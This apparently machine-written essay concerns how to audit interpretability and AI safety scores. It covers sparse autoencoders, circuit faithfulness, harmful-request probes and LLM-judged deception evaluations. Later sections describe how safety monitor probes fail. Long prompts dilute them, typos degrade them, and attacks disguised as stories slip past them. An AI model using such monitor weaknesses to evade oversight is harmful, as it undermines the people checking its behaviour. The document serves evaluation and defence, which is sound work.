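Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on synthetic activations built from known directions. Each activation had 100 numbers and was the sum of about 20 of 3,200 directions. They trained four SAE designs with the correct dictionary size and number of active features. When all directions were equally common, three designs explained about 67% of the variance, which would normally count as reasonably good. Yet BatchTopK, one of those three, had found only 3 of the 3,200 directions, while TopK had found 99.9% of them.

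With more realistic frequencies, where some directions are thousands of times more common than others, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, so they would look equal on a reconstruction score. But TopK found 43% of the directions, while the others found 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

TopK's success may not carry over to language models. It uses a fixed number of active features, which suits these samples better than text because they all have about 20. The planted directions were also independent of one another, unlike concepts in real networks. Planting the answer introduces domain assumptions, and methods that share them have an advantage.

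### When faithfulness ranks the worse circuit higher

Researchers use faithfulness to choose between circuits, which assumes that a better circuit gets a better score. Geng, Zhang and colleagues tested this assumption on 14 tasks in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026). Four are tasks for which people had already worked out a circuit in a pretrained language model: the John-and-Mary task, predicting a later year, completing Python documentation and predicting acronyms. The other ten come from InterpBench, a collection of small transformers with a known mechanism for each task.

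They used each existing circuit as a reference and made other circuits of the same size by swapping some of its parts, from one part up to 75% of them, for parts outside it. For every circuit, they calculated faithfulness on 100 prompts as the KL divergence from the full model's predictions. They then measured on 100 other prompts how often the circuit gave the full model's answer or, in the year task, any later year. A pair is misranked if the circuit with better faithfulness does worse on this second measure.

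The result depends heavily on what replaces the removed parts. The table shows the share of misranked pairs among the edited circuits in the pretrained models. The number in brackets is the average loss, in percentage points, from choosing the circuit with better faithfulness in those pairs.

| Task | Activations from other prompts | Average activations | Zeros |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| John and Mary | 6.1% (2.8) | 24.7% (6.3) | 19.5% (15.0) |
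| Later year | 4.4% (1.2) | 6.2% (1.1) | 53.4% (25.5) |
| Python documentation | 5.6% (1.5) | 12.7% (3.6) | 18.6% (5.5) |
| Acronyms | 7.8% (4.0) | 20.2% (15.7) | 33.8% (25.5) |

With zero ablation, faithfulness was slightly worse than a coin flip at choosing between circuits for the year task. In one InterpBench task, it scored an edited circuit higher than the known mechanism in 71.7% of comparisons. On average, those edited circuits matched the model's answers 61 percentage points less often than the known mechanism did.

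Circuits from automatic searches had the same problem. Geng and colleagues ran four search methods 30 times each on every task and compared each method's circuits in pairs. In the pretrained models, faithfulness misranked 13.2–24.4% of these pairs even when the replacement activations came from other prompts. Edge-SP with zeros as the replacement had the largest average loss, 11.75 percentage points, and faithfulness misranked 42.9% of its pairs. With activations from other prompts, Edge-SP's average loss was about 2 points and 13.2% of its pairs were misranked.

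The design explains part of the contrast between replacements. The second measure always used activations from other prompts, so a faithfulness score based on zeros was bound to disagree with it more often. When both used the same kind of replacement, most reversals were also small. Among the edited circuits in the pretrained models, the median loss was one percentage point, or about 3 answers in 300. Only 333 of 2,879 reversals had a loss of five points or more, compared with 10,607 of 16,234 with zeros. I think this is strong evidence against using zeros and a reason not to trust small differences in faithfulness under any replacement.

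Geng and colleagues attribute the reversals to the replacement signals that a circuit receives from the removed parts, which may disrupt one circuit less than another. To test this, they took 100 misranked pairs and restored the original signals at some of the removed connections. This corrected the ranking in 96 pairs, on prompts that were not used to choose which signals to restore. In 60 of them, restoring signals at about 5% of the possible places was enough.

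The explanation is plausible, but each pair had up to 50 attempts, and some restorations covered as much as 80% of the places. Running the same restorations on correctly ranked pairs would show how often they make a correct ranking wrong.

### How planted mechanisms differ from learned ones

Faithfulness misranked a smaller share of pairs of automatically found circuits on InterpBench (8.7%) than in the pretrained models (18.0%) when activations were replaced with those from other prompts. Replacing them with zeros raised the rates to 28.9% and 41.2%. The two groups also differ in their tasks and models, so the origin of the mechanism may not explain the whole gap.

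Planted mechanisms are probably tidier than the ones pretrained models learn. The ten InterpBench reference circuits reproduced 97–100% of their models' answers, but the published circuit for Python documentation reproduced only 34%, and several automatic searches found circuits that did better. Circuits that people have worked out in pretrained models are therefore hypotheses rather than known answers. Pretrained models also contain backup components and components that counteract others, which a designer has no reason to build in.

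Even a planted circuit can be hard to specify completely. InterpBench lists which components matter, but Geng and colleagues needed a list of connections. For one task, the 30 listed connections left out signals that the mechanism used, and reproducing its outputs took 587. A score that fails on a planted mechanism is unlikely to work on a messier one, though passing doesn't show that it will work in a pretrained model.

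### One circuit, two mechanisms

Averaging a circuit score over a data set assumes that the network handles every example in the same way. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, deliberately broke this assumption by mixing addition with a task that required recalling what a particular box contains after reading a list of which objects are in which boxes. They searched for circuits in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using EAP-IG and kept the top 5% of connections. Faithfulness is 1 if the circuit does as well as the full model and 0 if it does no better than an empty circuit.

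| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| An equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The separate circuits failed on each other's task, so the model apparently handles the two tasks differently. The mixed circuit scored well on both because it contained parts of both mechanisms. Of its connections, 15% appeared only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the box circuit, 28% in both and 2% in neither. Anyone who saw only the mixed circuit's scores would think it was a single mechanism.

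The same thing can happen within one task. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the sentence pattern, difficulty or subject matter. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on related variants in three models. They counted a circuit as failing to transfer if it did worse on another variant than that variant's own circuit, by more than the measurement noise.

| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
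| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| John and Mary | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Boxes | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |

Some failures were large. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for recalling the first item in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on the first item and 0.27 on the eighth.

Only the seven pairs in the last column are good evidence of separate mechanisms. When transfer works in only one direction, the harder variant may use the same mechanism plus extra parts. In Llama, for example, a circuit for adding three numbers also handled two, but the circuit for adding two did not handle three. The totals also depend heavily on the box task, which supplies 101 of the 136 pairs.

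### Many circuits, one computation

Makou, Niu and colleagues found the opposite pattern in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026). In their main task, which tests copying, a model sees five words followed by a target word, then ten other words, then the first five again, and has to produce the target. They drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to very common, plus a mixed sample. They ran ACDC three times on each of these five kinds of input for each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

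The circuits were interchangeable rather than specialised, although they differed between bands and were larger for rare words. Connections found in only one band also helped in the others. A core shared by most bands achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. Repeated searches within one band produced different circuits that worked equally well. A smaller study of subject-verb agreement gave similar results.

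Finding no difference is informative only if the tests could have found one. To check this, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy from the prompt when given one cue and to ignore the prompt and answer from memory when given another. They removed components from six of these networks and confirmed that the two rules relied on different parts. The same circuit tests then detected the difference. In the main study, the tests could reliably detect an advantage of at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points or so, depending on the model, so smaller differences between bands remain possible.

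A circuit's measured accuracy also depended on which connections the test kept. A strict test keeps only the connections that the search selected. A common looser test keeps every connection leaving any selected component, and it raised a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. A circuit can therefore pass the looser test because of connections that are not part of it.

The two studies agree where they overlap. Copying is close to the repeated-sequence task, in which all nine pairs transferred both ways. But one study varied how common the words were, which doesn't change the steps of copying, while the other varied position in a list, and finding the eighth item may require something that finding the first does not.

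Neither study supports counting mechanisms by comparing lists of connections. Makou and colleagues found different lists for the same computation, as expected from the network with components A and B. Rai and colleagues found a median overlap of 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways and 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way, so overlap did not distinguish the two groups, but testing each circuit on the other's inputs did. Some of the failures may still depend on EAP-IG, and repeating the comparison with another search method would show how many.

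An auditor who doesn't know which examples belong together can group them by which connections matter for each. Rai and colleagues tried this on the seven pairs that failed both ways, and it mostly separated the variants. The groups' circuits were clearly specialised in four of the seven pairs, compared with two when the groups were random. The grouping can therefore suggest hypotheses, but the auditor still has to confirm them with the transfer test.

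### Choosing a control for a new score

The control should remove the property in the claim and keep everything else. The choice therefore starts from the claim, not from the formula:

| Claim | Control | Expected result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training produced this feature | The same network with random weights of the same size | Much lower score |
| The layers compute this property | Random layers above the trained embeddings | Lower score |
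| The SAE learned when its features should be active | An SAE with a frozen random encoder | Lower score |
| This circuit is better than that one | A planted circuit and damaged copies of the same size | More damage, lower score |
| One mechanism handles the whole task | Circuits from each kind of input, tested on the others | Transfer in both directions |
| Two kinds of input share a mechanism | A network known to use two mechanisms | The tests detect the difference |

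The size of the weights matters in the first row because training changes it. Heap and colleagues found that random networks with weights the same size as the trained network's resembled the trained network more closely than the network before training did. A score can therefore distinguish a trained network from its starting point partly because the weights have grown. Karvonen and colleagues used the starting point as their control, so weight growth could explain some of the differences they found.

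As with IIA, the control must get the same training as the real case and the same search for the best layer or feature. It also shouldn't be too weak, because almost any score would beat the control that has noise in place of embeddings, and passing that test alone would be little evidence of what the network had learned.

A score that passes a null control responds to something training produced, but that may not be the property in the claim. A high IIA, for example, doesn't show that a trained network uses the variable, and flexible maps can produce one even on random weights. A failed null control is also easy to overinterpret. The sentiment probes did no better on BERT than on random networks, which shows only that probe accuracy can't separate what BERT learned from what can be inferred from the words alone. Reviews whose individual words suggest the wrong sentiment, such as "I expected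 to hate it and was wrong", would be a better test.

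## Deciding whether to rely on the score, and reporting it

After the tests, the assumption ledger usually contains some passes, some failures and some rows that nobody had time to test. The auditor can then use the score, restrict the claim, repair the score, or withhold it.

A score is ready to use when every assumption the claim depends on has held on the intended models and inputs, and the controls have come out as expected. Assumptions the claim doesn't need can fail without harm. For instance, attribution patching can misestimate the size of effects and still produce a good shortlist for exact patching.

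Restricting the claim works if people can recognise the cases where the score fails. A rigidity score can exclude turning vehicles because anyone can see that a vehicle is turning. Excluding "inputs where the model stores the property non-linearly" would be useless, since nobody knows in advance which inputs those are. Missing information is another reason to narrow a claim. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, records each attack result with its target model, judge, attacker's access and number of attempts. Where a paper left out such details, the survey gives only a narrower claim in words.

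Repairing a score makes sense when the auditor knows which step failed and can change it. The repaired score is a new score with its own assumptions, so it needs new rows in the ledger and a test on fresh data.

If neither option works, or the evidence is missing, the auditor should withhold the score. *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (Solozobov, 2026) describes a check on safety tests of AI agents that can return a verdict of "insufficient evidence". It measures whether the saved logs are complete enough to reconstruct the decision behind a safety claim, including what the agent had permission to do and what its monitor could see. In a constructed example, the check blocked a release whose logs scored 0.542 and passed a better-logged version at 0.667. The example shows that the rule can be automated, but not that the cut-off is in the right place. Withholding a score isn't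 a finding against the model, since an agent with poor logs may be safe.

### How much proof a decision needs

Let q be the probability that the score is misleading, B the benefit of relying on it if it is right, and L the loss if it is wrong. Relying on it is worthwhile when (1 − q)B > qL, which means

q < B / (B + L)

For a shortlist of components to patch, a wrong entry does about as much harm as a right one does good, so even q = 40% is acceptable. If a false pass would do 99 times as much harm as a correct pass does good, q has to be below 1%. Nobody knows these quantities exactly, but the formula shows why someone with the same ledger could reasonably use a score in research but not in a release decision.

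*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) applies similar reasoning to audits of whole companies. It proposes four levels of assurance, from a few weeks' review of one system to continuous checks designed to catch deliberate deception. The right level depends on the cost of the audit and how serious a mistake would be.

The stakes also determine which error matters more. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) set alarm thresholds for Google DeepMind probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They gave false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times the weight of missed attacks, because real attacks are very rare.

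Quick tests should usually come first. If any failure ends the audit and the tests fail independently, the auditor can minimize the average time by dividing each test's chance of failure by the hours it takes, then running the tests from highest result to lowest. Suppose adding neutral text to the inputs takes one hour and has a 30% chance of exposing a failure, while collecting human labels takes 20 hours and has a 50% chance. Starting with the text takes 1 + 0.7 × 20 = 15 hours on average, and starting with the labels takes 20 + 0.5 × 1 = 20.5. The auditor can skip any test whose result wouldn't change the decision.

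### A complete audit with invented figures

The figures in this example are invented. A company has a linear probe that detects harmful requests from the activation at the last token of a chat. Its AUROC is 0.96 on 500 harmful and 500 harmless short chats. The company now wants to run the probe on long agent transcripts, where thousands of tokens of tool output may follow the request.

The probe's formula uses a fixed position, so the auditor first appends neutral text after each request. The AUROC falls to 0.71. With this many chats, the sampling error is at most about 0.03, which is too small to explain the drop.

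Either the information is gone, or the probe is reading the wrong tokens. The auditor refits the probe on the request's own tokens, and the AUROC recovers to 0.94, so the information is still there. In a model that reads from left to right, later text can't change the activations at earlier tokens, so the 0.94 would hold however much text followed the request. Text before the request can affect those activations, and agent transcripts contain such text too, but this test doesn't measure its effect.

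Next, the auditor fits the original last-token probe to an untrained network of the same design and gets 0.88 on the short chats. That is 83% of the trained network's improvement over guessing (0.38 of 0.46), so much of the score could come from the words alone. Training still cuts the share of wrongly ranked pairs from 12% to 4%.

| Operation | Assumption | Where it would fail | Cheapest test | Result |
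| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read the last token | It carries information about the request | Text after the request | Append neutral text | Failed: 0.96 → 0.71 |
| Read the request's tokens (repair) | The request's location is known | Requests inside tool output or spread over several turns | Run on transcripts with such requests | 0.94 with the location supplied, otherwise untested |
| Take a weighted sum | Harmfulness has a fixed direction | Non-linear storage | Fit a non-linear probe | Skipped, as 0.94 leaves little to gain |
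| Credit the score to training | Words alone would not be enough | Requests with telltale words | Fit the probe to an untrained network | Mostly failed: 0.88 |
| Average over all thresholds | All false-alarm rates matter equally | A monitor that must rarely interrupt | Measure detection at 1% false alarms | Untested |

The auditor repairs the reading position, restricts the claim, and advises against using the probe to monitor agents until someone has tested the remaining cases. The claim that survives is:

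"A linear probe on the tokens of a short request ranks harmful requests above harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.94 when the request's location is known and neutral text follows it. This is weak evidence that the model recognises harm, because the original probe scored 0.88 on an untrained network. We have not tested text before the request, requests inside tool output, harmless requests that sound harmful, or detection at a fixed false-alarm rate."

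A monitor that reacts to words can still catch many harmful requests, so the result from the untrained network doesn't make the probe useless. But the result suggests where the probe will fail, and real probes have the same weakness. *False Sense of Security* (2025) found that a classifier counting words and short phrases nearly matched probes for malicious inputs, with an accuracy above 0.95 on most combinations of datasets. An auditor can run such a classifier in minutes, before setting up an untrained network.

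In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes clearly beat word-based methods on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching. Much of that advantage disappeared on an independent set of prompts, where the probes flagged 29–42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. A threshold chosen on one dataset didn't carry over to another.

### What a repair can break

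The Gemini probes had a similar problem with length, and Kramár and colleagues tried many repairs. The table shows some of these repairs, with alarm thresholds chosen on short prompts. The long prompts could be up to about a million tokens long.

| How the probe combines tokens | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on ordinary long prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
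| Learned weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Learned weighted average, trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Highest-scoring ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Highest-scoring single tokens, larger version | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |

A plain average dilutes a short request among hundreds of thousands of other tokens. Taking the highest-scoring tokens avoids dilution, but a long prompt offers many more chances for a harmless token to score highly, and this design flagged most ordinary long prompts. Training on long prompts worked well but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. Kramár and colleagues chose the ten-token window, which worked nearly as well with short training prompts. Even with the length problem fixed, it missed 42% of attacks that another model had disguised as part of a story.

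Typos show a similar trade-off. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) added about three small typos to each message and tested a linear probe that reads the end of the message. Its AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993, but its detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate fell from 97.4% to 85.4%. Averaging over the last 16 tokens reduced that loss from 12.0 points to 0.9.

They then put a typo in every second word. A small neural network that reads the whole message had lost only 0.3 points in the first test, but it lost 16.8 in this one, compared with 6.9 for the original probe. An auditor should therefore rerun every test after a repair, including those the old score passed.

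### Audits make assumptions too

Tests of image explanations are an early example of an audit that itself needed checking. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) proposed randomising a network's weights and checking whether its heat maps change, since a map that stays the same can't depend on what the network learned. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test on tasks built so that only one of several objects determines the answer, and some methods that had failed the original test passed. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) argued that the randomisation test favours noisy maps and can reward a map for changing even when the randomisation barely affects the network's output.

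Software errors can do as much damage as bad assumptions. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, checked their own audit of five safety benchmarks on two open models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. They edited 200 items per benchmark. Changes to wording or format should leave the score alone, while changes to the property being measured should usually move it, so their metric divided the second effect by the first. They found five kinds of failure:

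| Failure | Example from their audit |
| --- | --- |
| Edits that have no effect | A change to the answer labels never reached the scorer on TruthfulQA or BBQ |
| Unreliable answer extraction | The software found an answer in only 44% of Qwen's TruthfulQA replies and marked the rest wrong |
| Scoring that breaks the benchmark's rules | Mistral's 0.99 on CrowS-Pairs looked like excellent fairness, but meant that it almost always preferred the stereotyped sentence |
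| Broken pairing | The error bars treated the original and edited items as unrelated samples |
| A metric that doesn't suit the benchmark | Qwen's BBQ results didn't change with the demographic group, as fairness requires, so the metric gave it 0 |

The evidence for the fourth failure is the weakest, because they had no direct comparison of the error bars before and after the fix. In response to the failures, they propose a six-point gate:

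1. Edits reach the text that the scorer reads in more than 80% of cases, and any answer-extraction software can read at least 95% of replies.
2. The model's original score beats a trivial baseline, such as guessing, by at least two standard errors.
3. Changes to wording or format move the score by at least 0.02, so that the metric doesn't divide by almost nothing.
4. The error bars keep each item paired with its edited versions.
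5. The auditor states whether answers should change when the measured property does.
6. After each repair, someone inspects the scorer's raw output and adds a test that would have caught the bug.

The sixth point comes from a bug they introduced while fixing another one. Their new ToxiGen scorer used only the 50 most probable tokens, and on most items neither answer was among them. Changes to wording and format therefore appeared to have exactly zero effect, and the reason was visible only in the raw probabilities.

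Of the ten combinations of model and benchmark, three were ineligible because the edits or the metric didn't suit the benchmark. Three relied on an unvalidated scorer, and two failed points 2–4. The remaining two, both on TruthfulQA, were exploratory and had passed every check in force. None of the ten could have been confirmed, because confirmation required all six points and the last two were still only proposals, so the lack of confirmed results is not evidence against the benchmarks.

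Li and colleagues describe this as a single case study and their thresholds as engineering choices. The study shows that broken code can produce numbers that look publishable, but not how common such bugs are.

### Repeating the measurement under other reasonable choices

Even a bug-free audit involves choices that another competent auditor would make differently. A multiverse analysis repeats the measurement under many defensible combinations of these choices and checks whether the conclusion still holds.

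In *ASSERT*, Fogliato, Palia and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.5 for deception in conversation. They wrote rules for what counts as deception, had Grok-4.3 play a user in 120 conversations with GPT-5.5, and used GPT-5.5 as the judge too. It judged that the rules were followed in 82% of the conversations. When they generated new conversations from the same scenarios, the rate was 82–87%, so changes of about five points could be chance.

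Other choices made more difference. The rate rose above 90% when GPT-5.5 played the user. It also rose above 90% under a stricter standard of evidence for deception, and was about 80% under a looser one. Different judges produced rates from 80% to 95% on the same conversations. The rates from GPT-5.5 and Opus-4.7 were only two points apart, but the two judges disagreed on 26 of the 120 conversations.

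The researchers then had three models judge one another's conversations as well as their own:

| Judge | Rate for GPT-5.5 | Rate for Opus-4.7 | Rate for Grok-4.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 82% | 64% | 50% |
| Opus-4.7 | 80% | 97% | 67% |
| Grok-4.3 | 95% | 99% | 97% |

GPT-5.5 ranks first, second or last depending on the judge. The only comparison that holds under all three judges is that Opus-4.7 complied more often than Grok-4.3, and under one judge the gap is two points. Fogliato and colleagues advise against treating a gap as decisive if it is smaller than the shift that reasonable alternatives cause.

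Some scores are less fragile. In their audit of whether models infer sensitive attributes about people, the alternatives changed the overall rate by no more than about six points, while in their audit of crisis responses, changing how the behaviour was elicited shifted the rate by more than 30 points.

The result depends on which alternative judges the auditor considers reasonable, because including a poor one makes a sound conclusion look unstable and leaving out a good one can hide a real problem. The auditor should check each judge against human labels and drop those with high error rates, since disagreement between judges doesn't show which one is right.

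### What to report

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmark papers and found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53.4% gave evidence that the benchmark measures what it is supposed to. These percentages are approximate, because the reviewers agreed only moderately on a sample that they coded twice.

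A useful report on a score can fit on one page:

| Field | What to write |
| --- | --- |
| Construct | The specific property, and what the score doesn't cover |
| Domain tested | Models and versions, layers, kinds of input, lengths and languages |
| Assumptions | The ledger, including rows without a result |
| Tests | What changed, the result with its uncertainty, and any bugs and repairs |
| Controls | Untrained networks, simple baselines and planted answers, each with its score |
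| Untested cases | Where people may want to use the score but nobody has checked it |

The construct needs a more specific description than a word like "safety" or "bias". In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared how 56 benchmarks rank 53 models. Safety benchmarks that are supposed to measure the same concept often ranked the models quite differently. Rankings by accuracy on BBQ, a bias benchmark, were closer to those from reasoning benchmarks than to those from other bias benchmarks.

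The domain should include the configuration, because *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that a new system prompt, tool or filter can make a result outdated even when the model stays the same. For bugs, Li and colleagues recommend recording what the wrong result looked like, how someone found the error, and how much the fix changed the number. Bean and colleagues provide a checklist and suggest that a benchmark's developers explain every item they skip. The same practice would suit empty rows in the ledger, since "too expensive" and "could not change the decision" are very different reasons for leaving a row empty.

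### Cost and the problem of endless assumptions

Some audits take a lot of compute, such as repeated null runs for sparse autoencoders, but others take little. Li and colleagues ran their whole study in about 26 GPU-hours on a single consumer graphics card. The test that exposed the main failure in the invented audit only required running the model again on longer inputs. A team that lacks the compute for a test can still publish the score with a narrower claim.

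No audit can remove all assumptions, because every measure relies on some, including the audit's own tests. But a score and its tests don't have to rely on the same ones. Appending text relies on the added text being neutral, while the untrained-network test relies on randomising the weights to remove what training taught. If tests that could fail for such different reasons agree, one hidden mistake is less likely to explain all the results. Checking could go on forever, but the auditor can stop when no remaining failure that is reasonably likely would change the decision.
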